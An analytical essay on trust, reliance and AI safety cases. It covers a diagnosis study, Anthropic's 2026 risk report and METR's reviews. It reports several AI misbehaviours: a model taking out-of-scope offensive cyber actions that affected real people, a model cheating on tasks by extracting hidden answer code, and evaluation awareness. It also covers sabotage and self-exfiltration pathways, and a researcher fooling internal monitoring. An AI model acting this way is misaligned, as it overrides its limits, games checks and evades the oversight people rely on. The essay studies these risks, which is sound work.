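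The chain breaks if the consultant only repeated the developer's brochure, or recommends whatever earns a commission. The owner's state of mind could be the same in both cases. Jacovi and colleagues treat whether an expert deserves trust as a question about trust between people, which their theory leaves out. The omission matters because an owner who picks a careful consultant at random from a list of mostly careless ones passes the causal test by luck. To be justified in relying on the agent, the owner also needs reason to think this consultant would have noticed and reported a bad agent. It might be enough to know that the consultant has turned down other products and earns the same fee whatever they recommend.

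### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier used the word "reliance" for trust in inanimate objects, such as a stool someone expects to hold their weight. Jacovi and colleagues explain that people can feel betrayed when trust fails, but not when a stool breaks, because they never thought the stool had intentions. Jacovi and colleagues prefer "trust" for AI because people do attribute intentions to it.

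For a safety case, whether people rely on the agent matters more than whether they trust it. One employee may dislike and distrust the agent but rely on it because a manager insists. Another may trust it completely but still check every payment because the rules require it. A survey of staff trust would therefore give the wrong answer about how much either of them relies on the agent.

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and sometimes confuse it with appropriate reliance. They credit Lee and See (2004) with the first model of how the main ideas fit together. In this literature, calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do (for AI agents, the term refers to the match between the system's stated confidence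 and its results). Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies between better and worse systems. Appropriate reliance needs both. People who trust a system too much tend to misuse it, and those who trust it too little don't use it even when it would help.

Resolution is close to a graded version of the manipulation test. The toy shop's owner may by chance trust this agent exactly the right amount, which is good calibration, but the owner's resolution is poor because they would have trusted a much worse agent nearly as much.

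### How well people judge advice from AI

A person over-relies on a system by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies by overruling it when it is right. How often they agree with the system doesn't measure either, because someone who approves everything a good system does will have a high agreement rate but catch none of its errors.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest a direct experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The bookshop could do something similar by planting 50 wrong refunds among the payments its staff are asked to approve. If they stop 40, they catch about 80% of such errors. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's own, because staff who notice a refund of £4,000 may still miss one that goes to the wrong customer.

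According to Mehrotra and colleagues, studies of early computer advice systems found that users tended to follow advice even when it was clearly wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system gave people a more accurate idea of its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice. In a 2008 study of an aid for identifying targets in combat, however, people who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than people who didn't. These systems were much simpler than language models, but the gap between what people believe about a system and how they act on its advice may well persist.

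A language model's accuracy is poor evidence of the accuracy of a doctor who uses it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation study, describes two earlier trials. In one, physicians worked through written cases with either GPT-4 or conventional resources. GPT-4 did well on its own, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. A later trial gave physicians patient information in stages, with GPT-4 available throughout, and found a modest improvement, which suggests that how the model fits into the work also matters.

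A system could in principle help people decide when to overrule it by stating its confidence. That works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested were weak at this. With a system like those, a doctor who double-checked only low-confidence answers would miss many errors.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation supports warranted trust only if the user understands how the system actually reached its answer and can recognise good reasoning on the subject. A layperson can follow every step of a small decision tree for diagnosing heart disease without knowing whether the steps are medically sound. A cardiologist could judge the steps, but a language model's written explanation may leave out what produced the answer, as happened with the unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study in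 which a clinical tool's interface design could make doctors more confident in the tool without making them significantly more accurate.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Whether a person can reasonably rely on a system also depends on what they would do without it. A study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 seems to provide striking evidence on this for medicine. Their system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, considering possible diagnoses, asking for information and ordering tests.

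The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) argues that most medical tests of language models use fixed case descriptions or multiple-choice questions, whereas doctors decide what to ask next from what they have just learned. In the Microsoft test, the system, MAI-DxO, and the physicians therefore started with a little information about a patient and had to request the rest. A second AI system answered their requests from the original records, and a third compared the final diagnosis with the documented one. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that on 325 records of emergency admissions, MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% of cases and generalist physicians in 46.8%. It also reports that on 304 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% and physicians with reference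 materials in 36.1%.

Chance in the choice of cases can't explain the gap, because the margin of error on the system's emergency score is only about four percentage points. But the physicians' scores depended a great deal on how they worked. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that they got 22% of the harder cases right without reference materials and 36% with them. Outside a simulation, a generalist with a puzzling patient could also ask a colleague, refer the patient to a specialist or wait a day to see how the symptoms develop.

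The study gives clinicians a good reason to want a system like this as a second opinion. If the system suggests a blood clot in the lung that the clinician hadn't considered, a scan can confirm or exclude it before anyone starts treatment. The clinician then needs to believe only that the suggestion is worth a scan. The study is a much weaker reason to treat a patient based on the system's suggestion alone, because the system was wrong in about 64 of the 325 emergency cases and the clinician wouldn't know which ones. The percentages also count every diagnosis equally, including those where a mistake could be fatal.

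The study doesn't show what happens when the doctor and the system work together. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 cases, the doctor is right in 47, and their errors are independent.

| Out of 100 cases | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 38 | 42 |
| **System wrong** | 9 | 11 |

A doctor who always followed the system would be right 80 times. One who could always tell which of the two was right would be right 89 times. But a doctor who tossed a coin whenever only one of them was right would be right only about 64 times. A doctor who overruled the system in just a quarter of the 42 cases where it alone was right would lose more correct answers than they could gain from all nine cases where the doctor alone was right. This could partly explain why GPT-4 helped physicians so little in the first trial.

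Real doctors might do better than this because they have information that the system lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. They might do worse, since the cases that are hard for a system are probably hard for a doctor too. A study of how the system performs alongside clinicians would be closer to what a hospital needs to know, and International Business Times reports that Microsoft is preparing one at a Boston hospital. EconoTimes points out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the simulation also did not establish patient outcomes.

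Smithsonian Magazine describes a study from April 2026 in which a preview version of OpenAI's o1 outperformed practising physicians on real emergency records. This makes it less likely that such results occur only because published cases are tidy. However, the model worked from written notes alone, so someone had already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

A patient at home is in a weaker position than the clinician. The patient can't order a scan, may leave out the symptom that matters, and is probably using an ordinary chatbot instead of MAI-DxO. ICT&health notes that earlier research found general-purpose chatbots performed poorly at diagnosis. The patient could reasonably ask a doctor about a chatbot's suggestion, but not stay at home with chest pain because a chatbot called it harmless.

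Someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic has a different choice, because the alternative may be no medical advice at all. Using a chatbot could then be sensible even if it is much less accurate than MAI-DxO, particularly for deciding whether to make the journey. The lack of a doctor lowers the standard the chatbot has to meet, but it is not evidence that the chatbot is right, so the patient still needs some reason to think the chatbot meets the lower standard.

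### Writing down what a decision-maker understands

Executives who approve AI systems have less incentive than a patient or a shop owner to say "I don't really understand this". In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that executives should have to say when they don't understand a system. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that this is less true now that organisations decide faster and AI can produce documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

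Their main tool is a personal understanding statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision and sets out the evidence for that claim. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this was the right decision to consider. For each, the decision-maker should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how a change would affect it, raise serious objections and say how it might need revising.

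Nobody can do all of this for a complicated system, so the statement separates what the decision-maker understands directly from what they accept on someone else's authority. Barrett and colleagues call the second "warranted deference", and the decision-maker has to say why it is warranted. The toy shop's owner would have to explain why the consultant's judgement deserves trust, which the causal definition leaves open.

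The decision-maker also keeps a list of what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. The toy shop's list might look like this.

| Item | Owner's grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the language model produces its text | None | No, if the tests are sound | Record the gap |
| How the consultant chose the test requests | Knows only that tests took place | Yes | Ask, or justify deferring to the consultant |
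| What the agent does when the order database is down | Partial | Yes | Find out, or don't switch the agent on |

The register is the most convincing part of the proposal because the owner only has to find the few gaps that could change the decision, and doesn't need to understand neural networks before selling toys.

Deference becomes harder to justify in large organisations. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers, and they leave open what would justify the whole chain. If each person passed a serious doubt upwards 90% of the time, a doubt that began with the safety engineers would reach the chief executive only about 73% of the time. Some new safeguards have no established practice, so there is nobody to defer to.

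A team of four, with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, tried the method for 12 weeks. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The team couldn't make a case for deploying the agent as first planned, so they narrowed its use, added safeguards and changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. When they drafted the understanding statements, team members had to admit that they didn't fully understand documents they had worked on.

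This is encouraging, but the person who developed the method helped the team, and no comparison group worked on the same problem without the method. The team also devised tests of understanding for every part of the statement, but nobody took them. In one type of test, the decision-maker has to defend the safety case without help from AI. Another checks whether the decision-maker finds the logical flaw in a plausible AI-generated argument.

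These tests matter more than the rest of the form because a statement of one's own understanding is a self-report, and an executive could have a language model write a fluent one. Much like the manipulation test, the flawed argument makes the case worse to see whether the decision-maker's confidence changes. Until someone runs such tests, the trial shows that people can produce these documents and that doing so can expose gaps. It doesn't show that executives who sign them understand the system any better than those who don't.

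### People who never chose to rely on the system

The workers beside RobotCorp's robots didn't choose the coding agent and may not know it exists. The bank's customers may not know that an agent moves their money, and a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious can't ask who or what made the diagnosis. Under the definition Jacovi and colleagues use, such people neither trust nor distrust the system, because they perceive no risk from it and have accepted none. The manipulation test therefore has no trust to measure in their case.

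The workers' safety depends on other people's evidence, skill and checks. If RobotCorp's managers have good reason to use the agent, the company may be justified in relying on it, but the workers have none of the managers' evidence and no part in the decision. Barrett and colleagues partly address this problem by asking decision-makers to be able to explain their decision to those who bear the consequences. In their trial, however, team members played only the expert who writes the case and the executive who decides, and nobody played a factory worker. The top claim of RobotCorp's safety case included a target of 1 in 10,000, and the team listed among its unresolved doubts that nobody had derived that number.

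Some people who never chose a system still have limited ways to check or stop it. A worker might have an emergency stop button, and a bank customer can read a statement and report a strange transfer. A loan applicant rejected because of an AI-produced credit score has less information, since the rejection looks the same whether the score was right or wrong.

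## How published safety cases and risk reports reach their conclusions

Published safety cases and risk reports mix property, bridging, reliance and confidence claims, usually without labelling them. Confidence claims are about how far the evidence and reasoning should be believed. A reader who sorts the claims can find the steps that a conclusion depends on most and work out whose decisions that conclusion supports.

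### The inability argument

The simplest safety case for an AI model argues that the model can't do something dangerous, so releasing it won't cause that kind of harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, designs test tasks to represent each one, decides how to run the tests, and uses the results to argue that the model has no ability that poses an unacceptable cyber risk.

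Suppose the developer worries that a model could help an inexperienced attacker break into a company's network. It builds a practice network, and the model fails to break in on every attempt. That result is a property claim. The developer still needs several bridging claims before it can conclude that releasing the model is acceptable:

- The practice network is no harder to break into than real ones. A model might fail on a contrived puzzle but find a real company's unpatched server.
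- The testers got the best out of the model, so better tools or instructions would not have changed the result.
- The list of attacks is complete enough. A model that can't break into a network might still write the email that persuades an employee to hand over a password.
- Nobody will improve the model's scaffold enough to change the result while the safety case remains in force.

The word "unacceptable" also contains a judgement about how much risk other people should bear.

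The argument is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the model's goals or its users' intentions. But it no longer holds once a model has the ability. Mythos 5 attacked real targets during the AI Security Institute's tests, so Anthropic can hardly argue that the model is incapable of cyberattacks. A developer must then argue that the model won't use the ability harmfully, or that someone would stop it in time.

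Anthropic's reports have come to rely less on claims about what its models can't do. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models and developers' claims about them, describes the first report's claims in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two claims are about inability. A year later, most of Anthropic's claims were about the model's tendencies and the company's safeguards.

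### The claims in Anthropic's August 2026 report

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July 2026 and concentrates on Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

Anthropic considers eight ways a model with powerful access inside an organisation could use that access to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. A model might quietly hold back effort on safety research, sabotage that research, or plant weaknesses in code or training data to help later models. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It might also undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

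Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about these risks. It separates misalignment it has already seen from misalignment it may have missed, and pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of situations, from misalignment that depends on context.

| | What Anthropic claims | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Property, and also a bridge from "nobody found a problem" to "there is no problem" |
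| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Property, combined with a judgement of severity |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Property, supported by four sub-claims that are mostly bridges |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Property, supported by weaker versions of the same bridges |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Property of the company's staff and safeguards as well as its models |
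| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | The same |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Confidence |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Property of people's motives and of the training process |
| Overall | The risk is low | Worded as a property, but used to support reliance |

Anthropic combines the claims by adding up expected harm from five sources: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment, unknown context-dependent misalignment, pathways outside the eight, and misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately. Claims 7 and 8 cover the last two. Each of the other three sources is roughly a product:

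chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The chance of known misalignment is high because Anthropic has seen examples. The low total therefore depends on Claim 2, that the harm would be small, and Claim 5, that safeguards would probably stop it. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic doesn't argue that the harm would be small and is only moderately confident in its safeguards. That part of the total depends mostly on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

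Anthropic gives its ratings in words, so a reader can't check the multiplication. If "low" means 10%, low times low is 1%. If it means 0.1%, the product is one in a million, which is 10,000 times smaller. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative threshold of one in ten million per year is at least specific enough for a critic to argue that the risk exceeds it.

### How much depends on Claim 1

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. If the models lack these capabilities, a model that was planning sabotage would probably have shown signs of it, so the absence of such signs is good evidence that no model was planning any. That absence is much weaker evidence if the models have covert capabilities.

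The claim therefore affects several terms of the product at once. Suppose a model without covert capabilities has a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and a 40% chance of getting past the safeguards if it is misaligned. For a model with covert capabilities, suppose the two figures are 10% and 90%. The chance that a model is misaligned and gets past the safeguards is then 0.4% without covert capabilities and 9% with them. If there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, the overall figure is

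0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 9% = 0.83%

More than half of this comes from the 5% chance that Claim 1 is wrong. The numbers are invented, but any numbers with this pattern would make Claim 1 the most important to test.

Claim 3 has a similar weakness. Its four sub-claims are that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained misaligned models, "somewhat unlikely" given how Anthropic trained the models being assessed, and "unlikely" given its alignment assessment. From these, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

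Combining weaker evidence into a stronger conclusion is legitimate if the pieces are independent. Four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds of misalignment would together cut them sixteenfold. But the sub-claims overlap. The evidence from earlier models, from the deliberately misaligned ones and from the alignment assessment all depends on the assumption that people would notice severe misalignment, so all three could fail together if that assumption is wrong.

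Anthropic lists four limitations, and most are defeaters for these same steps. The models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case earlier models would be a poor guide. Evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

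The report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This could catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't add much to the case for Claim 1, because a model with strong covert capabilities and something to hide could write a reassuring review.

Claim 5 has the clearest chain of reasoning. For harm that people can still reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of these would happen where monitoring is in place, and that the company would notice at least one and act. If monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. The chance is only 30% if the model makes a single attempt, and it is no higher for ten attempts that all exploit the same blind spot than for one.

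The argument is therefore strongest against slow, repeated sabotage. Anthropic's pilot report (2025) had already found strong reassurance against harms that need long, reliable execution, and less against one-off actions. The August report treats irreversible harms separately for the same reason.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by thezvi, lists several other episodes that Anthropic disclosed in the same document, some of which bear on these steps. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, which is a gap in the monitoring that Claim 5 relies on. In another, training put pressure on the written reasoning that people read for signs of bad intentions. That could make a model's written reasoning less revealing, which would weaken the evidence for Claim 1. Neither episode shows that a model did anything harmful.

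### Why the rating rose

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk "very low". In April, when it assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, it chose "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August the rating became "low".

Anthropic changed the rating based on a judgement about how much confidence to place in the older arguments, several of which had become weaker. It noted in August that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so no single new measurement had forced the change.

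In the argument from earlier models, for example, Anthropic inferred that the next model would probably be similar to models people had used for months without finding severe misalignment. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because that model was so much more capable than Opus 4.6. The observations about Opus 4.6 hadn't changed, but the difference in capability made them weaker evidence about the new model.

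The argument from deliberately misaligned models also became somewhat weaker. Anthropic had reasoned that misalignment on that scale was unlikely to arise unless somebody trained for it. It became less confident of this after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Because this evidence came from another company's system, applying it to Anthropic's models requires a further bridging claim, that the two companies' training methods carry similar risks.

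The clearest new evidence about Anthropic's own models arrived too late to have much influence on the risk report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its account on 4 August, and Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the risk report.

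Anthropic's own test incidents make it uncertain how quickly the company notices such behaviour. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, eight days after the date the risk report covers and two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents show that harmful actions can leave a complete record and still go unnoticed for months. They don't refute the main argument for Claim 5, because they occurred in cybersecurity tests and that argument is about work inside Anthropic. But the claim that Anthropic would notice at least one attempt gives less assurance if it notices after the harm is done.

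In a September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout. This supports Claim 2, since most of the eight pathways involve a model that works against its organisation, which is a different problem from a model that pursues its assigned task too aggressively. But such a model could still harm people whose computers stand between it and its task. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

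The rating is only loosely tied to any particular result, as a small discrepancy in another document shows. In one version of the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic states that its overall assessment "remains" that alignment risk is very low, while in another version the assessment "remains" that the risk is low. The sentences that follow, about automated research and about chemical and biological risks, are identical.

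### Whose decision the rating supports

The rating mainly supports decisions by Anthropic, which has the safeguards described in Claims 5 and 6 and can investigate suspected problems, restrict a model or withdraw it. If the eight claims hold, Anthropic has a reasonable case that continuing to use and offer these models adds little to the risk of a catastrophe through misalignment. The claims do not establish whether that small added risk is acceptable to everyone else.

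The argument for relying on Claude is weaker when another AI developer uses it for its own research. That developer might monitor Claude less or give it more access, in which case Claim 5 would not apply. METR raised this point about an earlier report in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It wanted Anthropic to add an explicit assumption that no other major developer was using Claude at scale in a way that gave Claude greater opportunities for sabotage than it had at Anthropic. METR thought the case against sabotage at other developers would be substantially weaker without that assumption.

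Anthropic argues that outside customers use its models less than it does and in more conservative ways. That might no longer be true of a government department that let a model draft policy advice and manage officials' files, and the better the model worked, the more access the department would probably give it.

The rating is almost irrelevant to an ordinary business. Anthropic's April assessment explicitly excluded honest mistakes and intentional misuse, so a model could mistakenly send thousands of payments to the wrong accounts without affecting the rating. Misaligned behaviour also counts for little unless it could contribute to a catastrophe. A model with a low rating could therefore still cause a company a serious loss by damaging its systems while trying too hard to finish a task.

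### Where METR agreed, and why

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has so far mostly agreed with their conclusions about catastrophic risk, though often for reasons different from Anthropic's.

In the 2025 review, METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, but it didn't find all of the evidence relevant. Anthropic had mentioned that users could trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and METR replied that this has almost no bearing on how well the model carries out a complicated plan. METR also thought that with very expensive scaffolding the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks, but that this would still be far below the ability needed for dangerous sabotage.

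METR objected mainly to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic hadn't specified how complex the tasks had to be. A model may need to write down its working for a long calculation, but not for a simple thought such as "this looks like a test". METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. It considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models, and unlikely to create much risk in a model with such limited abilities. METR therefore kept Anthropic's conclusion but based it more on the model's limited abilities.

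That substitute was less available by March 2026, when METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic made four general claims: that its training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment, and that limits on the model's abilities would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards. METR agreed with three of them but was "uncertain" about the claim on hiding goals, which is similar to Claim 1 in the August report.

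METR had two major objections. It thought evaluation awareness and known misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, weakened the alignment assessment. If testing had missed these behaviours, it might have missed worse ones. METR also found little evidence for any upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do independently. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

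METR also objected that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without such a limit, a reader can't tell which test results would have changed the conclusion. METR learned privately that an experiment on hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that the other experiments contained undetected errors.

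METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the argument was strong enough at release.

Evidence from public use is also limited. By the same calculation used for error-free tests, four weeks without a major incident rule out only an average rate above about three incidents per four weeks. Such a record is good evidence against a model that misbehaves openly and often, but weak evidence against one that misbehaves rarely or waits for a better opportunity.

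The split between the conclusion and the argument was wider in METR's (2026) review of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. The report's survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also omitted the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

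METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Quoting only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" credits the February report with evidence it didn't contain.

METR has since published two reviews of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Such a review can find gaps between the claims but is much less likely to find a mistake in the underlying data.

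The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dates from November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The low rating gives some reassurance that the July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but anyone deciding when to prepare stronger precautions should probably start now, because the models may already have crossed the threshold.

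Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside review of documents like these is of limited use. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

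That seems right for claims such as "the threat modelling is sufficient", which no reviewer could test directly, but less so for the narrower steps. For instance, a reviewer could test how often monitoring detects planted sabotage, and the result would bear directly on Claim 5.

### OpenAI and Google

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company but outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covers 16 February to 16 March.

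One piece of evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. But METR (2026) explains in its June progress report that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitoring as the researcher did.

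The finding about the researcher is a property claim about the monitoring, and on its own it is alarming. The reassuring conclusion depends on a bridging claim that a model would have to do its planning in writing that monitors can read. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon gives a reason to recheck that claim for each new model, because the accidental penalty in one training run caused the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. If a model left plans for sabotage unmentioned in the same way, METR's inference would no longer hold, even with the monitoring software unchanged.

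Google's result is a property claim about that run and doesn't show whether anyone may rely on Gemini 4 Argon. It is useful because it identifies a condition that other people's arguments depend on, which a reader looking only for an overall safety rating would miss.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases in frontier training concern an earlier decision, whether to continue a training run. The relying party is mainly OpenAI itself, which must decide whether its safeguards are good enough for a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. A safety case that justified continuing the run would not justify releasing the finished model, because customers would give it new tasks and tools, and some would try to misuse it.

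OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, so readers should not assume that the resulting documents are full safety cases. A company can follow the guidelines completely and still lack an argument that its model is acceptably safe. A regulator who knows that OpenAI produced the required documentation would still need further evidence to judge the model's risk.

### The rest of the system's life

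Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on tests around the time of release and neglecting the rest of a system's life. This criticism applies well to the inability template, in which the developer tests a nearly finished model and the main question about the future is whether anyone will improve the scaffold. The template has little room for the decisions that gave the model its abilities and tendencies.

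The criticism fits the newer documents less well. Anthropic's August report covers all the company's relevant models at a given date, including one the company had not released. It also covers how Anthropic trained them, describes a review that takes place before staff use a model internally, and bases two of its eight claims on safeguards that operate while the models are in use. METR's Frontier Risk Report examines how companies used AI agents over a period. OpenAI's guidelines apply during training.

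Developers can also reply that they have to rely more on tests than aircraft engineers do. An engineer can explain from a wing's design why it will bear a certain load, and a test then confirms the calculation. Nobody can yet work out from a record of a model's training what the model will do when it has an opportunity for sabotage. A complete history of the training decisions would help investigators after an incident and might reveal risky practices, but it would not provide the assurance that a wing's design does. If this is right, developers rely heavily on tests mainly because they understand so little about their models, and writing the safety case earlier would only partly reduce that reliance.

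This reply explains the reliance on tests but doesn't make the tests more informative. It also doesn't address changes between reports. The dates covered by Anthropic's February and August reports are almost five months apart, and Anthropic released Opus 5 after the second date. PulseAugur's *AI risk reports must account for deployment-time misalignment spread* summarises an argument that misalignment could also spread among models while they are in use, and that many risk reports neglect this. If that happened, an assessment that was correct when published could be wrong a month later, even without a new release.

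Engineers in older industries deal with this by deciding in advance which changes reopen a safety case. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 similarly lists the claims that must remain true for the assessment to cover later models. Such a list could also cover events during use, such as a new kind of access for the model, a gap in monitoring or an incident at another company. It would also need to name someone with the authority to restrict the model while the assessment is out of date, because staff and customers will still be relying on the old rating.

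## When evaluation reports are used by people they were not written for

A retailer choosing a model for its refund agent will probably read the developer's summary, a news story or a vendor's web page, and never open the evaluator's report. Each of these sources has a different audience. They usually repeat the headline result but often omit the conditions attached to it.

### One result, from evaluator to buyer

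In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to the public. METR gave the model software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted such attempts.

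| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

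The rate of detected cheating was the highest among public models METR had evaluated on its own ReAct scaffold, but METR warned that a scaffold's instructions and a task's wording can affect that rate. OpenAI had to approve the post. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned in a footnote that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

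OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises this work in one paragraph and links to the full post. OpenAI kept the most important caveat, that METR did not consider the time horizon robust, but left out the three estimates, its own right of approval and METR's footnote. A regulator who relied on the card alone would have METR's judgement without knowing that OpenAI could have blocked part of it.

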